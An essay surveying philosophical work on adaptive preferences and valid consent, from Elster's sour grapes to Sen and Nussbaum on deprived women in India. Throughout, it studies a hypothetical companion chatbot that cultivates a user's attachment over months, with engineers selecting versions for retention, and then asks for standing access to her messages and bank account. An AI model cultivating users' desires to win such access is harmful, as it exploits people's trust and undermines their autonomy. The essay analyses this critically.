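# Adaptive Preferences and Consent Based on Desires the Persuader Cultivated

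## What consent does and why the origin of a desire matters to it

An adaptive preference is a preference that has changed to fit the options a person has. A cultivated desire is one that another party created or strengthened by its conduct over time. Both complicate the ethics of consent, because people agree to things based on what they want, and their circumstances or other people may have shaped those wants. For example, a wife may agree to go hungry because everyone around her taught her that husbands eat first, and a customer may sign a contract because the seller spent months making him want the goods. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about when such agreement really gives permission. The question now also arises for conversational AI systems that keep people company.

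### The power to permit

A traveller late for a flight asks to borrow a car, and the owner says yes. By agreeing, the owner releases the traveller from an obligation not to take the car, as Renzo explains in *Defective Normative Powers* (2022). Philosophers call this a normative power, an ability to change what people owe one another by deciding to. Hurd, in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), likened consent to magic, which "turns a rape into love-making, a kidnapping into a Sunday drive", a line Enoch quotes in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020). Even with consent, taking the car may still be wrong if the trip is trivial and the owner's family needs the car that week, though the owner can no longer complain of theft.

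Valid consent is agreement that makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who agrees. Much of ordinary life depends on consent. Renzo's examples are a patient who lets a surgeon operate, a neighbour who comes in to water the plants, and a parent who hands over money for a child's pizza. If nobody had the power to consent, the surgeon, the neighbour and the pizza seller could help only by wronging the people they helped. Permission can also be valuable when nobody uses it. For example, telling a friend she may borrow the car can strengthen the friendship even if she never does. Renzo adds that the power to consent also serves the person who receives permission, who has a strong interest in knowing what he may do without wronging anyone.

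Enoch points out in *Flawed Consent* that saying "I consent" is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid consent. A patient who sees the needle and stretches out her arm has agreed to the blood test without speaking. A man who hands his wallet to an armed robber, however eagerly, has not made the wallet the robber's property.

### Capacity, information and voluntariness

Medicine has the most settled account of what makes consent valid. According to the NHS's *Consent to treatment*, consent must be voluntary and informed, and the person must have the capacity to decide. The philosophical literature uses much the same conditions, though each is more complicated than it looks.

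Capacity is the ability to understand the relevant information and use it to reach a decision. IAI's *The limits of consent* gives the example of reputable tattooists, who turn away drunk customers. Someone who is blackout drunk can ask for a tattoo, but his request doesn't count as consent because he lacks capacity.

Informed consent requires information about the risks, the benefits and the alternatives. This requirement isn't met if the doctor lies or gives a prognosis in Latin that he knows the patient cannot follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* surveys a debate among philosophers about whether consent is valid when the person doesn't understand an honest explanation. Some hold that consent requires actual understanding. Others think a fair opportunity to understand is enough, since the person asking has then done his part. This matters in practice because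 volunteers in medical trials often misunderstand what they have joined, and many overestimate how much the trial will help them.

Voluntariness is the hardest of the conditions to define. Coercion plainly defeats it. On the usual philosophical definition, one person coerces another by threatening to leave her much worse off if she refuses, compared with either her present position or the one she is entitled to. Bioethicists also worry about undue inducement, an offer so attractive that it clouds judgement, such as airline tickets in exchange for a kidney. Having only one decent option is not enough to make agreement involuntary, since a rich patient whose only alternative to a very unpleasant drug is death can surely consent to the drug. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, argues that exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage also undermine voluntariness.

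Consent must meet each condition more fully when more is at stake, so surgery requires much more than a routine blood test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent describes a sliding scale, on which the demands rise with the intervention's risk, its impact on a person's life and the privacy of what it touches. They also rise when the person carrying it out has a conflict of interest and no supervisor.

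### Preferences and ways of changing them

A preference ranks one thing above another. Enoch shows that when people leave out the comparison, which is easy to do, they can mistake a choice among fewer options for a change in preference. In his example, a teenager would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She finds out that she lacks the talent for great music and chooses philosophy. If she still ranks composing first, her preferences have not adapted. She has taken the best option left, and she always preferred philosophy to law. Her preferences have changed in the interesting sense only if she would now choose philosophy even if she had the talent to compose. The same test distinguishes a woman who becomes a third wife because her community offers her nothing better from a woman who would choose that marriage over equality.

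Being content with a situation is different from preferring it. Enoch cites work by the philosopher Peter Railton on patients with permanent colostomies, who report greater well-being than they had expected, and greater than patients whose colostomies are temporary. Their feelings have adapted to their situation, but they would still rather live without a colostomy.

Autonomy is self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes an autonomous person as acting on desires and considerations that belong to her authentic self and are not simply imposed on her. Most accounts require both competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which means that her desires are in some sense her own. Enoch and Renzo both hold that consent has its force because autonomy is valuable. If so, doubts about whether a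 desire is a person's own also give reason to doubt the consent she bases on it.

Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and leaves her to weigh them. Coercion attaches a penalty to one of her options. Manipulation is a third kind of influence, and philosophers have not agreed on how to define it. Some think it bypasses or undermines reason, some that it works by trickery, and some that it is pressure too weak to count as coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

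Medical ethicists widely accept that manipulation undermines consent, but they agree much less about how to recognise it. The University Hospitals of Liverpool Group's leaflet *Informed Consent* describes a voluntary decision as one the patient makes "without persuasion or pressure" from professionals, family or friends. Taken literally, this would forbid a surgeon from arguing for an operation. A narrower rule has to separate good influence from bad, and there is no generally accepted test for doing so.

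### Ana and the chatbot

In a hypothetical case, Ana, a competent adult, starts using a companion chatbot, a conversational AI system for friendship, romance or emotional support. On the first day she would have refused it standing access to her messages and her bank account. She talks to it daily for six months and comes to want its company. The system then requests that access. The request accurately describes what the system will be able to read and spend and how she can withdraw permission, and it comes with no threat or reward. Ana gladly agrees.

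At that moment her agreement seems to meet all three conditions. She is sober and capable, she understands the terms, and nobody is forcing her. But the party that profits from her desire cultivated it over six months of conversation, and she would have refused a plain request on the first day.

One reply is that she lacked relevant information, because she did not know that the company built the system to make people attached to it. If the company tells her this too, she may say that she does not mind, and six months of attachment may be the reason. Another reply is that the system manipulated her, so her agreement was never voluntary. But the system hid nothing, told no lies and threatened nothing, so the standard definitions of manipulation do not clearly apply. Charm in general is hard to classify under those definitions. The entry on manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy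 lists charming someone into wanting to please among the tactics ordinarily called manipulative, but says that charm offensives do not seem to involve trickery.

One can also argue that nothing has gone wrong. People give old friends keys they would never give a stranger, and the friends earned that trust by being good company. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation and deception are pervasive in human relations and often benign. Her best-known example is the cultivation of romantic love, which may even require some manipulation. Anyone who thinks Ana's agreement is defective needs to explain how it differs from agreeing to marry after a courtship.

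It also matters what changed in those six months. Ana may always have wanted a trustworthy assistant and now have good evidence that this system is one, in which case she has learned something but her preferences haven't changed. Or she may prefer to keep her accounts private but fear that the system will respond less warmly if she refuses. She would then resemble a patient who joins her own doctor's study because she worries that refusing would affect her care, and medical practice treats such consent as invalid when the fear is well founded. The hard version of the case, and the one intended here, is that she now wants to share her life with the system and would want to even if refusing had no consequences. With real users these explanations will usually be mixed, and an outsider will find them hard to separate.

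### Where a shaped desire comes from

Some desires adjust to a fixed constraint. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, and the teenager, if she really does stop wanting to compose, has adjusted to the limits of her talent. No one imposed those limits on her, so if she later enrols in a philosophy department, it is hard to see why her change of heart should affect the department's right to charge her fees.

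Other desires adjust to an oppressive society. Enoch's example, which he takes from work by Natalie Stoljar and Serene Khader, is a young woman in a very conservative community who prefers to starve herself so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. No single person produced this preference. Her husband gains from a norm that he did not invent and may never have thought about. She has been wronged, but because many people over generations contributed to it, it is difficult to say what her agreement entitles any one member of the household to do.

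Ana's desire has a third kind of origin. The party that cultivated it later asks for her consent on the basis of it, and that party could have behaved differently. Advertising is an older example, in which the seller also creates the desire for the product. In 1958, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the consumer to a man beset by demons who fill him with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. Critics have answered that advertising rarely has such power. Michael Phillips, who collected a large body of evidence in 1997, concluded that advertising's opponents vastly overestimate its influence. Whether a party produced a desire is always partly an empirical question, so an accusation of cultivation can turn out to be false.

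A party can cultivate a desire without planning to. An algorithm that tests messages and keeps the ones that hold users' attention may settle on methods that people would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation doesn't require intention. Others maintain that it does, and say that such systems manipulate only in a looser sense, or blame the designers for taking too little care. The term "cultivated desire" leaves this dispute open because it refers to the effect of a party's conduct on someone's desires, whatever the party intended.

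The origins can also combine. A lonely person with few alternatives may first adjust to having little company and then become attached to whatever offers it.

### Three questions about Ana

People who feel uneasy about Ana tend not to distinguish whether the desire is hers, whether satisfying it benefits her, and whether her agreement permits the system to act. These questions can have different answers. A robbery victim's wish to stay alive is his own, and handing over his wallet serves it, but this doesn't give the robber permission to take the wallet. A volunteer in a risky trial may get no benefit and still give valid consent. A smoker who wishes she had no craving disowns the desire, but her agreement to buy cigarettes still permits the shopkeeper to take her money.

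Whether the desire is Ana's own depends on the theory of autonomy. On an influential view associated with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a desire is a person's own if she wants to be moved by it, as Ana does. But the six months may have shaped this endorsement along with the desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy notes that critics raise the same point about anyone under manipulation or oppression, whose reflective judgements may be as tainted as the desires they approve. Appealing to a still higher level of approval doesn't solve the problem, because that approval may have been shaped too. Some philosophers therefore look at how the desire came about. They then have to explain which histories stop a desire from being a person's own, since nearly every adult desire owes something to other people.

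Satisfying the desire may improve or harm Ana's welfare, but neither result would show whether she consented. The companionship may relieve her loneliness while the access to her account exposes her to loss. Doctors respect a competent Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion even when he will die without it.

The question of whether Ana's agreement permits the system to act is about what she can rightly complain of afterwards. Renzo describes a middle case, defective consent, which gives permission but leaves something owed, such as an apology, compensation or an explanation. His cases depend on the recipient of consent paying no attention to what the other person actually wills, and it is an open question whether cultivating a desire creates a similar debt.

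The content of the permission also matters. Access to private messages and a bank account rates high on nearly every factor that makes the requirements for consent stricter, and the party asking has an interest in the answer. Ana has also agreed to an indefinite series of acts she has not seen. Bioethicists usually disapprove of patients giving a doctor general permission to do whatever he thinks appropriate, and prefer that patients decide as treatment goes on. Some argue that no one can sign away the right to revoke consent to an intrusion on the body. Ana keeps a similar right to revoke access to her accounts, but she will use it only if she comes to want to, and the system may influence whether she does because it talks to her every day.

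## Elster on sour grapes and deliberate character planning

The best-known argument that the origin of a desire matters comes from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, whose book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox and the grapes. A slightly different version of a chapter from the book had appeared in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). Elster was criticizing utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one that produces the most total welfare. Economists often measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer. Elster was not writing about consent, but the flaw he found appears whenever someone defends an arrangement by pointing out that the people living under it are content.

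### Why resignation cannot justify exclusion

Suppose an official has to decide who gets the grapes. If she counts only preferences, keeping them from the fox does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he will never have them. The official would be justifying his exclusion by a preference that the exclusion produced. Almost any allocation could be justified this way if people were sufficiently resigned to it.

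The philosopher Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, finds two complaints against utilitarianism in Elster's argument. First, if people's preferences adapted without limit, any decision would satisfy them, so a utilitarian would have no advice to give. Second, some utilitarian advice would be wrong, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

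Elster develops both complaints using the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He imagines people who prefer pre-industrial life while they live it. Once industry arrives they prefer industrial life, but they also start to want a richer society that they don't have, and they end up more frustrated than before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that total satisfaction was 100 before industry and is 80 after it. With their new wants, people would rate the old life at only 50 and the richer society at 120. A utilitarian who looks only at rankings cannot choose between the old society and the new one, because people prefer whichever they live in. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to recommend the old society, by 100 to 80. Elster finds this unacceptable because he thinks the new frustration came with a gain in autonomy. He argues that the smallest loss of welfare cannot always outweigh the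 largest gain in autonomy, since we could then solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

Elster admits a gap in the argument. People may be frustrated because their hopes are unrealistic, and a utilitarian could fairly discount that frustration. *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study, found more frustration over promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that good prospects had given soldiers excessive hopes. Elster suggests instead that frequent promotion may have released them from the habit of wanting little. He concedes that the two explanations are hard to separate, because people who want something badly come to think it likely, and then want it more.

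### A process behind the person's back

Elster calls a preference adaptive only if it changed through a causal process that took place "behind my back". It is very hard to live with many desires that one cannot satisfy. Elster thinks that a drive to reduce the tension this causes, like the drive in Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, adjusts those desires to what is available without the person deciding on the change or noticing it.

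In character planning, a person sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change what she wants. She acts on a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. Stoics and Buddhists recommended character planning, and Elster does not object to it.

Learning can also look like adaptation. A farm labourer who dreads moving to the city may prefer it once he lives there. If he has learned what city life offers, moving him back to the farm will not by itself restore his old preference. If he has only got used to the city, he will come to prefer the farm again when he returns. Preferences that change to match wherever a person lives are a poor guide to where he should live. Whether a preference reverses is only a rough test of learning, as Elster says, because an addict's craving may not reverse either, though it doesn't come from learning.

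In precommitment, people restrict their options because of a preference they already have, whereas in sour grapes the restriction comes first and shapes the preference. Some couples, for example, marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Precommitment can turn into sour grapes: after some years, the couple may want to stay together only because leaving has become so difficult.

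Rationalisation changes what a person believes about his situation, while sour grapes changes how he values it. Elster imagines an employee who misses a promotion. If he says his superiors fear his ability, he is rationalising, because he has misread the facts. If he decides the top job was never worth having, his preference has adapted. If he rearranges his life to enjoy the free time his lesser job leaves him, he has planned his character. The fable is an imperfect example of sour grapes, since the fox is mistaken about the grapes themselves.

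Elster also describes the reverse of sour grapes, in which people want something more because they can't have it. Someone may prefer London while he lives in Paris and Paris while he lives in London. Elster finds this less troubling for ethics because losing such a preference makes a person both freer and happier, whereas losing a sour-grapes preference may make him freer but less happy.

Manipulation is the contrast that matters most for Ana. Sour grapes arises within the person, whereas a manipulator changes another person's wants from outside.

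### Grapes at 10 and berries at 6

Suppose two foxes both value grapes at 10 and berries at 6 when a farmer builds a wall around his vineyard. One fox adapts without noticing, while the other decides to become a lover of berries and learns where the best ones grow and how to tell them apart.

| | Value of grapes | Value of berries |
|---|---|---|
| Both foxes before the wall | 10 | 6 |
| After sour grapes | 3 | 6 |
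| After character planning | 10 | 11 |

Both foxes now prefer berries, and each will gladly give up any claim to the grapes if the farmer offers a basket of berries in return. Someone who knew only their final rankings could not tell the two foxes apart.

The two foxes' numbers differ as Elster would expect. He observes that adaptation usually downgrades what is out of reach, while character planning aims to upgrade what is available. Adaptation also tends to overshoot. The first fox values berries at 6, so he would have stopped hankering after grapes once their value fell to 6, but it fell to 3. The planner is better off, since eating berries is now worth 11 to him. In practice, though, an observer sees only choices and has to guess at the numbers. A planner can also work by downgrading, as when someone gets over an infatuation by listing the other person's faults. Elster accepts that, in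 general, we can tell adaptation from planning only by examining how the preferences actually changed.

A second test is to take down the wall. If the first fox's rating of the grapes goes back up to 10, he had adapted. His rating would stay at 3 if he had once tasted the grapes and found them sour. Elster uses reversal to distinguish adaptation from learning. It reveals less about the planner, who might keep his taste for berries or drop it.

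A third test is whether the person was free to do otherwise. If she wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows she is free not to, then a lack of alternatives did not produce her want. Ana seems to pass, because she could have stopped talking to the chatbot on any day of those six months. Unless loneliness had left her with nobody else, her desire is not adaptive in Elster's sense. But passing proves very little because, as Elster says, all sorts of other disreputable psychological mechanisms could still have produced the want.

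Elster also proposes, "quite tentatively", a formal condition that can be applied without knowing the history of a person's preferences. If she strictly prefers x to y when one set of options is available, she should not strictly prefer y to x when the set changes. Her strict preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a strict preference. His example of a violation is a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but who, once inside, comes to prefer being a guard even to being free.

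Both foxes violate this condition, since both used to prefer grapes and now prefer berries. The planner would have met it if he had raised berries only to 10, which was as far as he needed to go, instead of 11. The first fox would also have met it if his grapes had fallen only to 6, though he would have been just as unaware of the change. Some deliberate planning therefore fails the condition, and some unconscious adaptation meets it. A violation can be grounds for suspicion, but it does not replace an inquiry into what happened.

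### What makes one process better than the other

Even with the full history, it is unclear which part counts against the first fox. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes does not. The first fox may still love sweet, ripe fruit in general, yet he scorns these sweet, ripe grapes. The planner has changed his reasons along with his ranking, and now cares about things that berries have and grapes lack.

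The philosopher David Zimmerman objects that Bovens misses important kinds of adaptation because he wrongly focuses on the content of the preferences. A fox who unconsciously lost his taste for all sweet fruit would have a perfectly coherent outlook, but he would still have adapted. Coherence is an even weaker safeguard when another party shapes the preferences. A patient persuader will supply reasons for the new desire, so after six months Ana can probably give a very coherent account of why she wants to share her life with the chatbot.

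Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that sour grapes undermines autonomy but thinks Elster never explained why. Elster treats autonomous desires as whatever is left once the bad processes have been ruled out, which doesn't explain what makes those processes bad. Colburn rejects three ways of distinguishing adaptation from character planning that he finds in Elster's book. The first is that adaptation is "purely causal", but planning has causes too. The second is that adaptation is unconscious, but so is the process that makes people want food or sleep. The third is that drives shape adaptive preferences while second-order desires shape planned ones. Against this, Colburn uses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to want to be obedient, who suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. Her second-order desire for obedience shapes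 her preferences, but it may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers women few other ways to live.

In his own answer, Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and he argues that covert influence undermines it. An influence is covert in his sense if it can explain what a person wants only while it stays hidden from them. In an example he takes from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. If the manager then tells them what he did, some may find their own reasons for wanting ice cream and others may disown the craving. Either way, the hidden frames no longer explain a desire that they sincerely regard as their own. The first fox is in the same position, because he can't go on believing that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only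 because they are out of reach. The planner knew from the start what he was doing, so his change of preference didn't depend on a hidden influence.

This suggests we could test Ana's desire by telling her how the company designed the system and seeing whether the desire survives. If it doesn't, covert influence probably helped produce it. A desire that survives is harder to interpret, since her attachment may be why she doesn't mind the design. Colburn also claims that freedom from covert influence is necessary for deciding for oneself, but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

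Others doubt that adaptation is a defect. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many preferences that philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates the good ones from the bad by the person's own appraisal of them. This test works well in ordinary life, since a runner who takes up swimming after a knee injury and comes to love it has no reason to distrust that love. The test is less reliable for cultivated desires, because whoever shaped the desire may also have shaped the appraisal.

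The philosopher Dale Dorsey calls adaptive preferences a red herring. He argues that a preference never deserves less weight merely because it is adaptive, and that anything wrong with it must have another source. Colburn's account partly supports him, though Colburn sets out to rescue Elster's. If covert influence is what undermines autonomy, then adaptation is only one example of it, and the cinema audience is another, although nobody took away any of their options. This is a reason, when assessing Ana's consent, to focus less on whether her desire counts as adaptive and more on what the company and its system did to her.

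### Rulers who benefit

Rulers usually gain when people resign themselves to having little, but that doesn't show that the rulers arranged it. Elster quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, who suggests that the supreme exercise of power is to get other people to have the desires you want them to have. Elster thinks Lukes could mean either that rulers deliberately instil these desires or only that the desires happen to suit the rulers.

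Elster finds it implausible that rulers deliberately instill adaptive preferences in their subjects, and cites the historian Paul Veyne's work on classical antiquity. Rulers can inspire devotion by the way they behave, but only if they are not trying to, just as nobody can make another person spontaneous by ordering it. Subjects want so little because wanting more would be unbearable, not because their rulers benefit. Elster adds that the oppressed may invent an ideology that justifies their oppression without having invented the oppression itself.

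In general, the benefits of something do not explain why it exists until someone shows how they help bring it about. The reviewer of Elster's *Explaining Technical Change* in the London Review of Books accepts this. Biologists can explain an organ by its usefulness because natural selection links the usefulness to the organ's existence. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, notes that the social sciences have no comparably general mechanism. He adds that if a sociologist does find the link in a particular case, the link itself is the whole explanation.

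The company behind Ana's chatbot could defend itself with this argument. It profits from her attachment, but a café owner may profit from a lonely regular without having made him lonely. An accuser would need evidence of feedback, and a software company may well have records of it. If its engineers compared versions of the system and kept the one that brought users back most often, the profit from attachment helps to explain why the system behaves as it does. Veyne's point about devotion is also weaker here. A ruler who strains to be loved may let the effort show, but engineers can learn by trial and error what makes people attached without anyone having to pretend.

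### When someone else does the planning

Suppose the farmer spends the summer feeding a third fox the best berries by hand, until the fox values berries at 11 and grapes still at 10, the same values as the planner. The change was deliberate and made the fox value the available berries more, so it outwardly looks like character planning. But the farmer, not the fox, planned it, and he wanted the grapes for himself.

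Elster addresses such cases only briefly, condemning the deliberate manipulation of wants "out of hand on grounds of autonomy", and possibly on grounds of welfare too. The rest of his argument suggests why. He accepts character planning because the person acts on her own desire about what to want, and the third fox had no such desire. But if manipulation means any deliberate shaping of another person's wants, Elster has also condemned parents who play music to a child in the hope that she will love it. Few people think that she has a complaint when she grows up to be a violinist. Elster doesn't explain how the farmer differs from the parents. The difference may be that the farmer has an interest in the grapes, or that he keeps quiet about it.

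It would also be too strict to accept only the desires that people have planned for themselves as a basis for consent. Elster came to think that he had been too enthusiastic in his earlier work about choosing one's own character, and wrote that there is "hubris in the view that one can be the master of one's soul". Hardly anyone has planned more than a few of her desires, so if only planned desires could support consent, most ordinary agreements would not be valid.

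Planning carried out by someone else can count as a person's own. In a footnote, Colburn considers someone who has tried and failed to change his own character and turns to an expert in covert persuasion. He won't notice the expert's techniques while they are working, but he openly decided to use them. Similarly, a smoker who hires a hypnotist to rid him of his craving has no complaint about how it was done if the hypnosis works. He would have a complaint if the hypnotist also left him with a craving for more hypnosis, because he never asked for that.

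Ana asked for company. She might even have asked the chatbot to help her become more trusting, in which case she chose some of the change in herself. She still would not have chosen to want to give the chatbot access to her bank account, unless she had asked for help with wanting that too.

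## Sen and Nussbaum on people who have learned to want little

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum brought into the debate about adaptive preferences the many people who have never wanted what they lack. Unlike Elster's fox, who once wanted the grapes, these people grew up without the thing they lack or learned as children that it was not for people like them. Sen and Nussbaum wanted to know how to judge whether a person's life is going well, and what her government owes her, when she does not complain.

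### Contentment under deprivation

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but content because religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has led him to accept his situation. Sen doubts that anyone could believe this man is doing well. Sen thinks happiness is valuable, but that other things are too.

An economist might treat happiness only as a measure of how much a person values other things, but it can mislead even then, because she may still value something she has learned to be happy without. Desire is a better measure, since people usually desire what they value. But Sen argues that we desire things because we value them, and that it would be odd to give desire as the reason for valuing something. A woman who has no desire to read may therefore still have good reason to value reading.

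Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, explains why deprived people often want so little. If they see no prospect of change, they can avoid a lot of disappointment by taking pleasure in small mercies and wanting only what seems feasible. Measures of happiness or desire then understate how badly off they are. Suppose a district can afford one well. The people of one village lost their clean water last year and are furious, while those of another have never had any and are calm. An official who relies on complaints will build the well in the first village, even if the second has more disease.

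Some scholars went further and doubted that personal welfare was a usable idea in traditional societies. They observed that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, might not understand the question or might answer about her family's welfare instead. Sen replied that this attitude helps sustain inequality, and that undernourishment harms her whether or not she has an opinion about it. He also cited population figures, which do not depend on anyone's opinion. India had about 93 women for every 100 men, compared with 102 in Africa. At the African ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women.

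### The widows of Bengal

Sen's best-known figures come from a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine (Lal and Seal 1949, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*). The survey included many widows and widowers. According to Sen's account, which Nussbaum relays in *Women and Human Development*, 45.6% of the widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of the widows did. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen regards as the more subjective rating. Since Indian widows tend to be especially deprived of food and health care, Sen concluded that quiet acceptance had muted their dissatisfaction.

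That conclusion depends on knowing that these widows were in worse health than the widowers, but Nussbaum relies on what is true of widows in general, not on medical examinations of the women in the survey. The widows may have been younger than the widowers, since brides were usually younger than grooms. A widow who depended on her relatives might also have known that she was ill but thought it unwise to tell a stranger. The survey question was also about health, not about what people wanted, and someone who underrates her illness may still want a doctor. The figures are a good reason to distrust self-reports from badly deprived groups, but much weaker evidence that the widows had stopped wanting to be well.

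### Vasanti and Jayamma

Nussbaum draws her main examples from women she met in India. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it. Eventually she left, and she now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Nussbaum (2012) adds that Vasanti earned a small income from sewing and repaid a loan from her brothers with a bank loan she got through the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA).

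Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself, so she supported the children, and she also did all the housework. According to Nussbaum, Jayamma saw nothing wrong with any of this. Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women in a desert village in Andhra Pradesh with no reliable clean water. Before a government programme taught them about health and their rights, they apparently felt no anger and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they lobbied the local government for water, electricity and a health visitor.

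Nussbaum thinks Vasanti had adapted least, because she always wanted the violence to stop. She lacked the idea that she had a right not to be beaten. Jayamma and the village women first had to see that their situation was bad.

Elster's definition covers people who lose a desire once they find they cannot satisfy it. Nussbaum follows Sen in including lifelong habituation, so her notion also covers the village women, who had never known anything better. Her notion is narrower in another respect. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, but she gave up the ambition when she saw that she couldn't be. This fits Elster's definition, but she thinks she is probably better off for it. The village women's adjustment is different, in her view, because people have a right to clean water but no right to be a great soprano. So to tell a harmful adaptation from a sensible one,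 we need to know what the person stopped wanting, or never wanted, as well as how that happened.

### Informed desires and the list of capabilities

Many economists and philosophers had hoped to avoid such judgements by counting only informed desires. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that a person's "true" preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Nussbaum asks what that state of mind would be for Vasanti, who was afraid of her husband and of destitution. If Vasanti would need to be free from fear and hierarchy and have a sense of her own worth, then Harsanyi has added his own values to what people happen to want.

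The philosopher Richard Brandt tried harder to keep values out. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", a process of repeated reflection on the facts without pressure, reward or evaluative language. He expected this to remove people's aversion to collecting rubbish or marrying someone of another race, because they had learned it from their culture and not from experience. Nussbaum objects that people also learn to hate cruelty and love justice from their culture, and Brandt did not want to remove those attitudes.

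In another of Nussbaum's examples, the influence is deliberate. SEWA members made videos of poor women doing new things, such as working in health care, and the women who watched them became more confident. Most people would call this progress. Hardly anyone would call it progress if the videos had taught women to hide at home and expect beatings, though the method of persuasion could have been the same. Nussbaum doubts that any purely formal test could distinguish the two cases.

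Nussbaum therefore starts from a list of central capabilities, things that every citizen should be able to do or be. They include being healthy, being safe from violence, being able to read, taking part in politics and holding property on equal terms with men. On her view, citizens settling basic political principles should count a habitual preference for having one of these capabilities, but not an equally habitual preference for going without it.

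This looks like a bias in favour of Nussbaum's own values, and she defends it partly by pointing out that these preferences tend to change in only one direction. Women who have learned to read do not want to become illiterate, and the village women would not go back to their old lives. Elster used the same kind of evidence to tell learning from adaptation. Nussbaum treats what people desire as support for her list, but not as its foundation.

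### Making the best of bad options

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, denies that most of these women ever preferred their conditions. She defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another given all the relevant information, which need not involve longing. On a diet, she has stopped craving cheese, but she still prefers it to tofu because she would choose it if it didn't make her gain weight.

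Baber ranks Vasanti's options from best to worst: first a home without beatings, then a home with occasional beatings, and last no home and no beatings. Vasanti believed the best option was out of reach, so she took the second. When her family unexpectedly took her back, she chose the home without beatings. Jayamma would gladly have taken a better job but saw no point in worrying about one she could not get. Baber contrasts both women with the hostages in the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, who grew attached to their captors. One even begged to be allowed to leave with them. Because the hostages were not eager to escape when they had the chance, Baber accepts that their preferences had really changed.

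Baber is right that the evidence about Jayamma is thin. Jayamma's failure to protest fits either interpretation, and Baber complains that Nussbaum never discussed with the women what rights they believed they had. But Baber's argument depends largely on her definition of preference, because she counts ignorance of other moral codes as missing information. The share of Nigerian women who said a husband may beat his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Baber suggests that many of these women were only describing local rules and had not yet heard of others. But if learning about a different morality counts as gaining information, almost any change of values can count as discovering what one preferred all along. Nussbaum could answer that Baber's fully informed woman has already acquired the values in dispute.

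What might be wrong with Jayamma's agreement to work for low pay depends on which interpretation is correct. If Baber is right, nothing is wrong with Jayamma's desires, and the problem is her lack of alternatives. Ana's case is more like that of the hostages, since she could easily leave the chatbot but does not want to.

### Who decides what people should want

The philosopher Alison Jaggar objects that although Nussbaum consulted women in India and scholars from many countries about her list, Nussbaum herself decided which of their views were informed enough to count. Nussbaum did change the list because of what others told her, however. She had given property rights little prominence until Indian women convinced her how much owning land in their own names mattered to them. She added living in relationship with animals and nature because Scandinavian participants insisted on it.

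The history of that last item also supports Jaggar. Some South Asian participants thought it was a romantic flourish when people were suffering, and Nussbaum concedes that there is no international consensus on it. She says this should lower confidence in the item, but she remains strongly convinced that it belongs on the list. Consulting others improved the list, but Nussbaum alone still decided what went on it.

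The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that people are too quick to call disabled people's preferences adaptive. Many disabled people say they are happy as they are, and others often dismiss this as making the best of a misfortune. Barnes replies that the dismissal assumes that disability makes a life worse, which is the point in dispute. The same reasoning would let a bigot discount gay people's satisfaction with their lives.

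Someone who suspects adaptation can partly answer this objection by asking people what they prefer as well as whether they are content. Railton's colostomy patients were content but did not prefer their condition. Some disabled people, by contrast, would not take a cure. Those who have also lived without the disability know both lives, so a critic needs some further reason to override their judgement. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, cites a similar warning from the philosopher Serene Khader that outsiders may mistake a lack of options, or a reasonable trade-off, for a distorted preference.

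### Do people get used to poverty?

According to set-point theory in psychology, people react strongly to a change in their circumstances and then return to a level of satisfaction that depends on their temperament. A World Economic Forum article (2015) describes a rival hypothesis, that people do not adapt to lacking basic necessities.

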